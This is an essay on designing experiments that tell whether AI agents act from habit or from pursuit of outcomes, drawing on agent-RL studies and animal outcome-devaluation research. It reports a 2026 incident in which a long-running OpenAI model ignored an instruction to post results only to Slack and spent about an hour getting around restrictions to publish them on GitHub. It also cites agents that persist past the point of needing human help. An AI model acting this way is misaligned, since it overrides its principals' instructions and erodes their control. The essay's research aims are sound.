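# How to test whether an AI agent acts from habit or in pursuit of outcomes

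## The two explanations and what each predicts

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools. It reads a task, issues a command or fills in a form, reads the result and acts again, until it finishes or gives up. Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to reward. Compared with models trained for conversation, these agents often retry more, ask less and work around obstacles. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, in the company's internal use, earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, while a new model trained for long-running tasks often kept trying.

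Such a change has two broad explanations. The training may have given the model habits, or context-bound reflexes, which are actions triggered by features of the situation regardless of what their outcomes are currently worth. Or the training may have made the model outcome-seeking, meaning that it chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects and what those outcomes are worth.

The distinction comes from psychology, where the usual word for outcome-seeking is "goal-directed". *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) applies it to AI agents. It defines a habitual action as one that a cue triggers because the cue was present when the action earned reward. The standard test is outcome devaluation, in which the experimenter makes the outcome worthless after training and checks whether the action declines.

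### Chat training and agent training

Both kinds of training start from a model that has already learned to predict text. In chat training, the model writes one reply to one prompt, and a scoring model built from human or AI preferences gives the reply a number. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, write the quantity that this training maximises as

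$$J_{\text{chat}} = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[r(a)],$$

the average score $r$ of a reply $a$ that the model, $\pi$, produces. The episode ends with the reply. In agentic reinforcement learning the episode runs over many steps, the actions include tool calls as well as text, and the quantity becomes

$$J_{\text{agent}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

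Here $\tau$ is the whole sequence of steps, $s_t$ is the state of the environment at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. The reward $R$ is zero except when the agent completes the task or, in some cases, makes partial progress. The survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) draws the same contrast between single replies, where preference training works well, and agent tasks, which involve long chains of dependent steps and sparse rewards.

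The agentic objective could raise persistence, the number of attempts an agent makes before it stops or asks for help. An episode that ends at the first error usually gets no reward. If the fourth attempt works, the episode gets the full reward, and the update makes the two failed retries more likely along with the successful one.

But the update doesn't determine what the model has learned. It may have learned a rule such as "after an error, try a variation", or it may have learned to estimate whether another attempt would work and to retry only if so. If most errors in training are fixable, the two earn nearly the same reward. They behave differently on unfixable tasks, but there the agent gets zero whether it stops early or late, so training penalizes a pointless retry little or not at all. A post from Redwood Research makes the more general point that an AI could have any of several motivations,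 from context-dependent patterns to long-term goals, and still behave in ways that reinforcement learning rewards.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared the quality of a small model's next actions before and after agentic training, in identical situations. In ordinary situations, the trained version chose better only 46.8% of the time on a multi-step coding task and 42.8% of the time on a grid-navigation game. When the researchers inserted a wrong action just beforehand, the figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. The trained version's lead in completed tasks shrank or even reversed when turns were tightly limited.

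A gain concentrated after errors looks like a routine triggered by errors. The recovery actions were good ones, which rules out blind repetition but not habit, since a habit can work very well in the environment that produced it.

How persistently an agent works also depends on its prompt and the surrounding software, not only on the model. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents office tasks with and without an instruction to see the work through, which was backed by automatic reminders whenever an agent stopped early. The instruction and reminders raised the median number of tool calls per run from 22 to 41, with no change to any model's weights. A comparison between a chat-trained and an agent-trained model therefore has to hold the prompt and software constant. Otherwise, testers will mistake persistence produced by the instructions for an effect of training.

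### An invented example

Suppose a company has an assistant that its developers trained on coding tasks in a terminal, where access errors were common and a second or third approach usually got past them. A user now asks the assistant to file an expense report through the company's web form, and it gets an access error when it submits the report. The measure is how many more attempts it makes before it stops or asks the user for help. In this made-up case, the chat checkpoint (the version saved after conversational training) makes one more attempt, and the agent checkpoint (the version saved after the coding tasks) makes six.

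Real agents get into this position. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added faults, such as a read-only source folder, to otherwise solvable repair tasks. They marked the step by which an agent had seen enough to know that it needed outside help. When a fault did require such help, 98.6% of runs reached that step, but 33.5% of runs continued until they hit the 80-step limit. Chen and colleagues attribute this to training for completion. That is plausible, but they compared eight finished models, not one model before and after that training.

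Even with a clean comparison of checkpoints, six attempts instead of one would not show why the model persists. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a task where a model could measure a block as often as it liked. More measurements might mean that the model was more committed to an accurate answer, or that it had got stuck repeating its own output. An experimenter can't distinguish these explanations from the count alone, but can do so by changing something and seeing how the count changes.

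### The explanations as two rules

A habit maps a cue to an action. A cue is a feature of the situation, such as wording or file layout, that can change without changing what is at stake. If $c(s)$ stands for the cues in situation $s$, the rule is

$$a = h(c(s)).$$

An outcome-seeker considers what might follow from each action. It multiplies the probability of each outcome $o$, given the action, by that outcome's value, adds up the products and takes the action with the highest sum:

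$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{o} P(o \mid s, a)\, V(o).$$

Neither formula requires the network to do this arithmetic explicitly. They describe what the choice depends on.

In the expense case, suppose a report filed without help is worth 10, a report filed with the user's help is worth 6, and each attempt subtracts 1. Another attempt works with probability $p$, and if it fails the agent asks for help. Trying once more is then worth $9p + 5(1-p) = 5 + 4p$, while asking straight away is worth 6, so the outcome-seeker tries again as long as $p$ is above one quarter. Each failure should lower its estimate of $p$, and it asks for help once the estimate drops below one quarter.

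The two explanations make different predictions when the facts change but the screen stays the same. In one case, the user mentions that the employer has already paid, so nobody needs the report. Both 10 and 6 become 0, another attempt is worth −1, and the outcome-seeker stops at once. In another case, the user explains that only an administrator can unlock the account, so $p$ is 0 and the outcome-seeker asks at once. This second change removes the contingency, which is how much more likely the outcome is if the agent acts than if it does not. The habit rule contains neither $p$ nor $V$, so if the error message triggers six attempts in the original case, it also triggers six after either change.

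$V$ stands for what the agent values, which may differ from what the user values. An agent might be pursuing the confirmation screen rather than the reimbursement. Telling it that the employer has paid would then not devalue what it was pursuing, so it would continue, and an observer could easily mistake this for habit.

### Four hypotheses

Whether an AI agent acts from habit or in pursuit of outcomes is really two questions. The first is whether cues or expected outcomes drive its actions. The second is whether the disposition is general or confined to settings like those in training. Combining the possible answers gives four hypotheses about the agent.

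Under *narrow habit*, particular features of the coding environment trigger the retries, perhaps the exact wording of a terminal error. Under *broad habit*, the trigger is more abstract, something like "an action of mine was blocked", so it can occur in the expense form as well as in a terminal. Under *context-bound goal*, the assistant weighs outcomes when it treats the task as coding, and otherwise behaves much as the chat checkpoint did. Under *general outcome-seeking*, it weighs outcomes wherever it works.

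How broadly a disposition applies is easy to confuse with whether habit or outcomes control it. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained one base model in two ways. The version trained by imitating examples relied on familiar tool names. The version trained by reinforcement followed the tools' meaning better, but it was poor at recognising that a task had no solution. Following meaning across new names shows that a disposition is fairly general, but not that outcomes drive it, because a broad habit of carrying on would also survive a change of names and would keep the agent working on an unsolvable task.

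The table's baseline is a familiar coding task with a familiar error, a wanted outcome and a fair chance that retrying helps. All four hypotheses predict high persistence in that case. Each cell shows what one hypothesis predicts when one feature of that case changes.

| Hypothesis | Error reworded, still a coding task | Comparable obstacle in the expense form | Outcome made worthless, coding cues unchanged | Retrying made useless, coding cues unchanged |
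|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow habit | Falls | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Broad habit | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Context-bound goal | Unchanged | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| General outcome-seeking | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls | Falls |

No single column separates all four hypotheses. Moving the obstacle to the expense form separates the narrow hypotheses from the general ones, but broad habit and general outcome-seeking still predict the same result. Making the outcome worthless separates those two, but it cannot show how broadly an outcome-driven disposition applies. Schulz and Scheuber require that, in experiments on machines, a result count as evidence for a hypothesis only if its rivals predicted something else.

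The predictions also hold only if the agent has registered the change. If it didn't register that the employer had paid, its continued attempts don't show whether it acts from habit. Experimenters need a manipulation check, a separate measurement of whether the agent registered the change.

A harder objection is that the sentence "the user says the employer has paid" could itself be a cue, and the model could have a habit of stopping when it reads such sentences. With enough fine-grained cues, a list of habits can reproduce any pattern in the table, including the last row. No behavioural test can completely rule this out, but an experimenter can devalue the outcome in many ways that training is unlikely to have covered. If persistence falls each time, explaining the results by habit requires another special cue for each one, whereas outcome-seeking explains them all without new assumptions.

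### Mixtures

Real agents need not fit only one explanation. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes, based on research on people, that a single action may come from habit, goal-directed control, or both.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate grid mazes and found what looks like a mixture of habit and goal pursuit. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference to the agent's performance, as one would expect if it tracked the goal rather than the look of the layout. But when the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. This suggests that keys act as a cue for a habit, but does not establish it, because an agent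 that wrongly expected to need the key would also fetch it.

In the expense example, a mixture might show up as a fall in the average from six attempts to three once nobody needs the report. Researchers should check the individual runs before attributing half the behavior to habit, because an average of three can mean three attempts in every run or six in half the runs and none in the rest. The second pattern could arise, for instance, if the agent overlooked the user's remark half the time.

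### Why the answer matters

The post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. A narrow habit of retrying should mostly disappear when the assistant works outside the terminal. A broad habit carries over to the expense form, where it produces attempts that benefit nobody, but it should not produce new strategies suited to that setting, which general outcome-seeking could.

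A single episode reveals little about which explanation is right, as an incident from 2026 shows. OpenAI had told its long-running model to post the results of an internal evaluation only to the company's Slack. The model instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which were to post results on GitHub, and spent about an hour getting past the restrictions that stood in the way. That effort could be outcome-seeking, but it could also come from habits that coding tasks would reinforce, such as following the instructions that come with a project and trying again when a step is blocked. Nobody varied the cues, the outcome or the contingency, so the episode fits every row of the table.

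The two explanations also call for different remedies. If the assistant persists out of habit, its developers can train it to respond differently to the cues that trigger the habit, for example by stopping to ask after a second access error. If the habit is narrow, training on coding examples may be enough. If the assistant is pursuing an outcome, the same training might suppress one route to it and leave the others as attractive as before. The developers would have to change what the assistant values or offer it an acceptable alternative to finishing the task.

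A fix can also work without showing why it worked. When Chen and colleagues gave agents a tool for handing the problem to a human, with instructions on when to use it, the share of runs that exhausted the step limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. This drop in the average could have happened because the tool acted as a new cue for stopping or because it made stopping worth more.

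## Changing surface cues while the stakes stay fixed

If a cue triggers the expense assistant's retries, changing the cue should change the number of retries, even when everything that matters to the outcome stays the same. To test this, the experimenter gives the agent two versions of a task that differ in a single cue and compares how long it persists in each.

### Building the pairs

The experimenter first lists the cues from training that could have become triggers. For the invented assistant, these would include the wording of terminal errors, tool names, file layout and stock phrases from the instructions, such as "make the failing test pass". Developers can make this list from their own training environments. Outside testers usually have to guess, and may find no effect only because they never tested the cue that triggers the behavior.

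Each cue then gets its own pairs. For the wording of errors, one version of the expense form could return "EACCES: permission denied" when the assistant submits the report, and the other could return "You do not have permission to submit this report". The underlying fault, the value of the report and the chance that a retry works stay the same.

One way to keep the consequences equal is to leave the environment alone and edit only what the agent sees. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, built software that sits between an agent and an online shop and rewrites the page before the agent reads it. In their notation, an action $a_t$ moves the website from state $s_t$ to the next state, and the agent receives an edited version of what the site displays:

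$$s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t), \qquad \tilde{o}_{t+1} = I(o_{t+1}).$$

The experimenter changes only the editing function $I$. $T$ is the same in both versions, so each action has the same effect in both.

In the shop, agents chose between two products. Cherep and colleagues used 50 product pairs and ten added sentences, such as "This product is a best seller!". Each sentence appeared under the first product, the second, or neither, which gave 1,500 set-ups for each of 17 models. Testing each sentence under both products was necessary because position also affected the choice. GPT-4.1 Nano was 88.8 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it viewed that product first.

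Editing only the text doesn't guarantee equal stakes, because text can change what a choice is worth. For example, "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", another of the ten sentences, describes a better deal. The products also differed in rating and price at first, so the researchers repeated the experiment with products that had the same rating, and then overwrote the prices to match as well.

In the expense example, an experimenter can check that both versions are equally difficult by running a fixed script on each and comparing how often it succeeds. Translation can also introduce unintended differences between paired versions. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) used existing prompts in five languages for a game with penalties. The Arabic and Chinese versions listed penalties but told the agent to maximise a reward. Han and colleagues kept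 the wording and treated the five languages as five different prompts. A difference between Arabic and English in their data could therefore come from the goal sentence rather than the language.

### The cue effect

If $N$ is the agent's persistence, the cue effect of $c$ is the mean of $N$ with the cue minus its mean without it:

$$\Delta_c = \mathbb{E}[N \mid c \text{ present}] - \mathbb{E}[N \mid c \text{ absent}].$$

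Suppose the assistant averages 9 attempts after the terminal-style error and 3 after the same error in plain words. The cue effect is 9 − 3 = 6 attempts. If the form shows each wording half the time, the overall mean is also 6, as in the original example, so a tester who recorded only the mean would miss the cue effect.

Each version needs many runs because an agent's output varies from run to run, and the pairs should cover many tasks in case the wording matters in only one. If the difference between versions has a standard deviation of 5 attempts across 50 tasks, the standard error is $5/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.7$, and a 95% interval for the effect runs from about 4.6 to 7.4. The step limit also has to be generous, because stopping every run after five attempts would reduce the 9 to 5 and remove most of the effect.

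A narrow habit would produce an effect of 6, but so could a context-bound goal, because terminal-style text might lead the assistant to treat the expense form as a coding task, and it pursues outcomes in coding tasks. The experimenter can check by using the same two wordings in an ordinary coding task. There, the plain wording should make little difference if the assistant has a context-bound goal, because plenty of other signs show that the task is coding, but it should still cause a drop if the assistant has a habit tied to the terminal wording.

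### Rotated mazes and useless keys

The maze experiments by Arghal and colleagues are among the closest examples of this design. Their agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, which received the whole maze as text and chose one move at a time. The researchers generated 300 mazes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and ran the model ten times on each. They then reflected each maze, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it (turned its rows into columns) or swapped its start and goal. These changes preserve the maze's size, wall density and shortest route length.

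The researchers compared the success rate and the share of moves on a shortest route for each pair of mazes. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences within pairs by size and checks whether the increases and decreases balance. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference to either measure. The smallest p-value was 0.179, for the effect of swapping start and goal on the share of moves on a shortest route.

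Arghal and colleagues conclude that task-relevant information, rather than incidental features of a layout, drives the agent's behaviour. I think that is too strong for this test. Suppose the model were better at moving right than left. Reflecting a maze would help it when the goal had been on the left and hurt it when the goal had been on the right. If the random mazes contained both equally often, these effects would cancel out, and the test would find nothing even though direction mattered in every pair. They could cancel because neither a maze nor its mirror image is treated as the version with the cue. Always subtracting the result with the goal on the left from the result with the goal on the right would fix this.

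The experiments with a key have a cue that is either present or absent. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. In the version without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. There, 75% of non-optimal moves went towards the key, but these were few, since about 97% of all moves were optimal. The 75% figure also has no baseline, because Arghal and colleagues did not run this maze without the key, and some of the same wrong turns might have happened anyway.

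They did run such a control for another maze, which had two equally short routes to the goal and a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. If it would otherwise have split evenly between the routes, the key made it take that route about 17 percentage points more often. But the model might have taken that route more often even without the key, for instance because it tends to move up before moving right. The key's effect could then be much smaller, or zero.

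The control could settle this, because it was the same maze with the key removed. Arghal and colleagues report its success rate (75.5%, against 71.4% with the key), its share of optimal moves (74.3%, against 76.0%) and the average overlap between routes with and without the key (65.6% of squares). They don't report how often the model took the same route when no key lay on it, which is the figure to subtract from 67.3%. The overlap can't replace that figure, because the model's output is partly random and two runs without the key would also differ.

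Following the cue also takes extra steps in only one of the mazes. In the maze with two equal routes, an outcome-seeker could use the key to choose between them without lengthening its path. In the maze without a door, a detour to the key wastes steps, and the prompt included an instruction to use as few as possible. The 17% there is therefore better evidence than the 67.3% that the cue led the model to act against the stated goal, provided the model correctly identified the key as useless.

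### Changing the units of the payoffs

Han and colleagues tested a cue that an exact theory predicts will have no effect. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that player received 0 and the other received 10. The researchers prompted each copy to minimise its total penalty.

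The researchers multiplied all the penalties by a constant $\lambda$, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. The numbers stood for nothing outside the game, so this was a change of units, unlike a change in what an outcome is really worth. In the outcome-seeking rule, a positive constant makes no difference to which action comes out best:

$$\arg\max_{a} \sum_{o} P(o \mid s,a)\,\lambda V(o) = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{o} P(o \mid s,a)\,V(o).$$

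The full experiment tested every combination of five models, ten scales, five languages and four pairings of "cooperative" and "selfish" personas. It repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 10,000 games. The table gives each model's lowest and highest rate of cooperation across the ten scales.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.371 | 0.452 | 0.081 |
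| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 0.399 | 0.494 | 0.095 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.682 | 0.872 | 0.190 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.438 | 0.680 | 0.243 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.274 | 0.910 | 0.636 |

The gap between the highest and lowest of ten averages will be above zero even if scale has no effect, because averages vary by chance. Han and colleagues therefore shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times and recomputed the gap each time. For every model, the actual gap was larger than nearly all the shuffled ones (p ≤ 0.0025).

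The models' cooperation also changed in different directions. Grok mostly defected when the numbers were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary scales, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the numbers grew. Averaging the five models reduced the range to 0.154, which is smaller than the individual ranges of three of them. Experimenters should therefore calculate the cue effect separately for each model.

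One cue can also change the effect of another. At the two smallest scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative, but at larger scales this reversed. A tester who tried the personas at only one scale could have concluded that the selfish persona raises cooperation or that it lowers it, depending on the scale chosen.

None of this proves habit. Changing $\lambda$ should have no effect on an outcome-seeker only if the penalties are all it values, and the persona and the story about a criminal interrogation did not grow with $\lambda$. Suppose an agent also values staying in a cooperative character, and that this is worth 3 at every scale. In a single round against a partner who will cooperate, defecting saves it $2\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ it saves 2, so the agent cooperates. At $\lambda = 10$ it saves 20, so the agent defects.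 Its behaviour changes with the units even though it is pursuing outcomes. This example doesn't fit Grok, which cooperated more as the numbers grew, but some other value that didn't scale might. Han and colleagues propose removing the story or the persona to test such explanations.

The models may also react to how small numbers look. In a check on Gemini alone, writing the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by about 0.01, while raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 in the three-decimal format changed it by 0.096. Extra zeros therefore explain little of Gemini's response, though other features of the numbers still could.

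### Nudges in a game with known payoffs

A nudge steers a decision by changing how the choice is presented, without removing any option. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, gave 14 models a game that other researchers had already given to people. The player sees a table of baskets, each holding unknown numbers of several prizes, and how many points each prize is worth. The player can uncover cells before choosing a basket, and the score is the basket's value minus the points deducted for uncovering cells. Each model played about 300 to 340 trials per type of nudge and prompting method.

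In one experiment, a particular basket was labelled as the default in half the trials. People chose it 51% of the time without the label and 88% of the time with it, a cue effect of 37 percentage points. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini accepted the default every time. Several stronger reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people.

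Accepting every default was a good strategy, even though it looks like a reflex. The default was the basket with the most prizes, and a model that took it at once lost no points to uncovering cells. According to the study's preprint, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* by Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), the four models that always accepted earned about 179.5 points on those trials, while people earned about 175. The models' 100% acceptance rate could therefore come from either a habit of accepting defaults or a correct estimate of their value.

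Random suggestions give better evidence, because the suggested basket was no better on average than the others. People took the suggestion 35% of the time when it came at the start and 25% when it came after they had provisionally chosen another basket. Many models took late suggestions more often, in 42% to 77% of trials, and in the trials with suggestions most models earned less than people did. But the suggestion also uncovered one high-value cell for free, so it gave information as well as a recommendation. A cleaner comparison would uncover the same cell in both versions and add the recommendation to only one.

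A third nudge changed the stakes. To highlight one kind of prize, the researchers reduced the points deducted for uncovering its cells from 3 to 1. Uncovering those cells more often is therefore partly a response to the smaller deduction, so comparing trials with and without highlighting doesn't measure the effect of the cue alone.

With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 accepted 99% of defaults, and the rate fell as its reasoning budget rose. At the medium setting, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet all accepted defaults less often than people did. Both members of a pair therefore need the same reasoning setting, so that the experimenter doesn't mistake an effect of the reasoning budget for an effect of the cue.

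### When behaviour changes with the cue

Even if changing a cue changes the agent's behaviour, the cue may have worked by changing the outcomes the agent expects. A terminal-style error might suggest a technical fault that another route could get around, while "You do not have permission" might suggest that a person has decided against the action. An agent that pursues outcomes and interprets the messages this way should try harder after the terminal-style error.

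In the running example, a modest difference in expectations is enough to make a pure outcome-seeker produce the whole cue effect of 6. With the earlier values, another attempt is worthwhile as long as its chance of success, $p$, is above one quarter. Suppose that after the terminal-style error the assistant starts as if it had seen 4 successes in 7 similar attempts (57%), and that each new failure adds one attempt to the total. Its estimate falls to 4/8, then 4/9 and so on, and reaches 4/16, or one quarter, after nine failures. If the plain wording makes it start from 2 successes in 5 (40%), its estimate reaches 2/8 after three failures, which is six fewer.

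As a control, the experimenter can give the assistant the same explicit information in both versions, for instance that the two messages come from the same fault and that a retry works about one time in three. In separate runs, the experimenter can ask the assistant to estimate the chance that another attempt will succeed. If the estimates match but the assistant still makes 9 attempts after one wording and 3 after the other, the difference is much less likely to be due to what the wordings suggest about the chance of success.

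The shopping experiments by Cherep and colleagues include something close to this control. For six models, they added a note about the user, such as "The user doesn't trust recommendations from experts." With that note, the effect of expert endorsements almost disappeared. A habit triggered by endorsements should have persisted, so the models probably treated endorsements as evidence that the product would serve the user better. The note might instead have worked as an instruction to ignore endorsements, but that response would still be more flexible than a simple habit.

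Testers can also check whether the cue outweighs a real difference in value. In the same study, adding a nudge raised GPT-5's chance of choosing a product by 13.4 percentage points when ratings and prices could differ, and by 53.3 points when both were equal. The larger effect is not stronger evidence of habit, because an agent pursuing outcomes might reasonably use a weak hint to break a tie. Stronger evidence would be an agent following the cue when another option is clearly better.

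Misunderstanding can also produce a cue effect. The assistant might stop because it took the plain message to mean that the form had already accepted the report. In Arghal and colleagues' maze without a door, the prompt still explained how keys open doors, which makes it more plausible that the model mistakenly believed it needed the key. They suspect an association that the model learned from text about games, where keys usually mean progress. Their readings of the model's internal activity suggest that many of its other poor moves came from mistaken pictures of the maze.

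Comprehension questions control for misunderstanding. The experimenter copies the conversation at the moment of the error, asks the model in one copy what failed and whether the report has gone through, and lets the other copy continue uninterrupted so that the questions don't influence the behaviour under test. In the maze, the questions would be whether there is a door and whether the key is needed. The experimenter can also state the answers in both versions and check whether the effect remains. If the model goes out of its way for a key that it correctly describes as useless, misunderstanding is no longer a good explanation.

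### When behaviour stays the same

An experiment can miss a small effect, so the tester should decide beforehand how small an effect would be negligible, say half an attempt in either direction, and call the effect negligible only if the whole confidence interval falls within those limits. With the standard deviation of 5 used earlier, this takes about 385 tasks even if the measured effect is exactly zero. An experiment with 50 tasks could find no significant difference and still be consistent with an effect of more than one attempt.

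Even a precise estimate that changing the error's wording has zero effect doesn't rule out a broad habit. The habit's trigger could be as abstract as "this task is unfinished", which stays true when the wording, the tool names or the language of the form changes.

Experimenters can also make pairs that differ in a more abstract cue, such as a sign that the task is incomplete. Both versions of the form could show the same error for the same report, with a progress bar reading "Step 3 of 4: incomplete" in only one of them. The bar adds no new information, since the error already shows that the report hasn't gone through. If the bar raises the number of attempts from 6 to 10, signs of incompleteness themselves make the agent more persistent. If it makes no difference, the error alone may already have been enough to trigger the habit.

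The more abstract a cue is, the harder it is to change without also changing the stakes. A form marked "complete" while the report is still unfiled gives the assistant false information about the outcome, and an outcome-seeker that believes it will stop. To separate broad habit from outcome-seeking, the experimenter instead has to leave the error and the unfinished form unchanged and make finishing worthless.

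## Outcome devaluation in animals and people

Psychologists first devalued outcomes this way in experiments on rats that pressed a lever for food. Each step of the procedure rules out another explanation, and researchers have long disagreed about whether one of those steps worked in studies of human habits.

### The procedure

In the first stage, a hungry rat presses a lever and gets food pellets. In the second, with no access to the lever, the rat comes to dislike the pellets or loses interest in them. In the illness method, the rat eats pellets and then gets an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and the experimenter repeats this until the rat avoids the pellets. In the satiety method, the rat eats as much of the food as it wants shortly before the test. In the third stage, the rat has the lever again but gets no pellets for pressing it, and the experimenter counts the presses.

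The lever has to be absent during the second stage because a rat that fell ill just after pressing might learn to avoid the lever itself. Bad results weaken habits too, so a fall in pressing would then not show whether the rat had been acting from habit or in pursuit of the outcome.

Withholding the food in the third stage prevents the same confusion. If pressing still delivered pellets, a rat with a habit would taste the food it now dislikes and stop pressing only a little later than an outcome-seeking rat. In a test without feedback, called an extinction test, the rat's new dislike can reduce its pressing only if the rat remembers that pressing leads to those pellets.

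But rats also press less when pressing produces nothing, or when illness or a full stomach makes them less active. The experimenter therefore needs a comparison group whose earned food kept its value. Suppose rats press 10 times a minute at the end of training. In the test, rats that dislike the food they earned press 3 times a minute, while rats that dislike some other food press 7 times. The fall from 10 to 7 is unrelated to the value of the earned food, and the remaining difference of 4 presses is due to it. Rats acting purely from habit would press 7 times a minute in both groups.

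Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, used this comparison. Every rat earned one food by pressing and received a second food regardless of what it did. The experimental group then acquired an aversion to the earned food, and the control group to the free food. The two foods came on separate days in the first experiment and alternated within each session in the second. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less in the test without feedback. Because a stronger aversion in that group could have produced the same difference, Adams and Dickinson also ran reacquisition tests, in which pressing could earn food again. These confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

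### Rats that had not learned the new value

A rat can also keep pressing because it doesn't yet know that the food has become unpleasant. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a row, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. Half the rats got the lithium injection right after the session, and the other half got it six hours later, a delay that had not reduced the value of the sugar water in earlier work.

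In the next day's test without feedback, the rats with the immediate injection performed the second action less than the others did, but they performed the first action just as often. This suggested that the first action was a habit and the second was not. When sugar water was available again, the same rats soon cut back on both actions, but this couldn't show whether either action was a habit, because a habit would also have weakened.

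A second experiment settled the question. All the rats got the injection immediately, and before the test, half of them tasted the sugar water again while the others tasted plain water. The rats that tasted the sugar water again performed the first action less than the others did. The rats had been pursuing the sugar water all along, but the illness didn't change how much they valued it when choosing that action until they tasted it again.

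### Overtraining

*Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) describes a later experiment by Adams, published in 1982, on the effect of long training. Rats that stopped training soon after learning the task pressed less once they had an aversion to the food. Rats that trained for much longer kept pressing in the test. This persistence after overtraining became the standard mark of a habit.

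Habit formation also depends on how actions earn rewards. On a ratio schedule, a reward comes after a certain number of presses, so pressing faster earns more. On an interval schedule, a reward becomes available only after some time has passed and the next press collects it, so extra presses gain the animal little. According to Smith and Graybiel, animals can form habits on variable interval schedules without extended training.

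A conspicuous cue can also make animals insensitive to devaluation sooner. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, 13 rats trained in separate trials, each beginning when the lever slid into the cage. Satiety reduced their pressing after one session, but they rapidly became insensitive to it with further training.

Other animals stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) describes a classic study in which rats learned two actions, each of which earned a different food. After the rats had trained extensively, the experimenters paired one food with a toxin and then let the rats choose between the actions without feedback. The rats worked less for the food that had made them ill. They often didn't stop completely, and some researchers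 took their continued responding as a sign of habit. Eder and Dignath point out that the rats might have been checking whether the action still produced nothing, or might not have lost all interest in the food.

A second action could preserve sensitivity because it gives the animal a reason to keep comparing. In a model by Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, an animal stores an estimate of each action's worth, with some uncertainty attached. It can act on the stored estimate at once, or spend time $\tau$ working out the action's consequences afresh. It does the latter for action $a$ in situation $s$ only if

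$$\text{VPI}(s,a) > \bar{R}\,\tau.$$

The left side is the value of perfect information, which is the average gain from learning exactly what the action is worth. Knowledge counts as a gain only if it would change the choice. The right side is the reward the animal forgoes during the delay, where $\bar{R}$ is the reward it usually collects per unit of time.

A rat might have a stored estimate of 10 for pressing a lever, with a standard deviation of 1, while doing nothing is worth 1. The estimate is very unlikely to be wrong by enough to make doing nothing better, so the expected gain from learning the exact value of pressing is practically zero. The rat therefore relies on the stored estimate and presses. That estimate stays at 10 when the food loses its value away from the lever. If the rat instead has two levers, each with an estimate of 10, learning the exact value of one would change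 its choice about half the time, and the average gain is about 0.4. If the delay reduces reward by only 0.1, the rat keeps working out the consequences, and its choice reflects that one food has become unpleasant.

Training animals on two responses doesn't reliably prevent habits, however. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity of Distinct Actions to Reward Devaluation*, mice had two levers and two rewards, and only those with short training pressed less for the devalued reward. *Stimulus control of habits* reports that rats were insensitive to devaluation in a task with two responses, where a separate cue signalled when each response would be rewarded. The number of training sessions alone therefore doesn't predict whether an animal has a habit, because the reward schedule, the available alternatives and the cues also matter.

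### Mice with their heads held still

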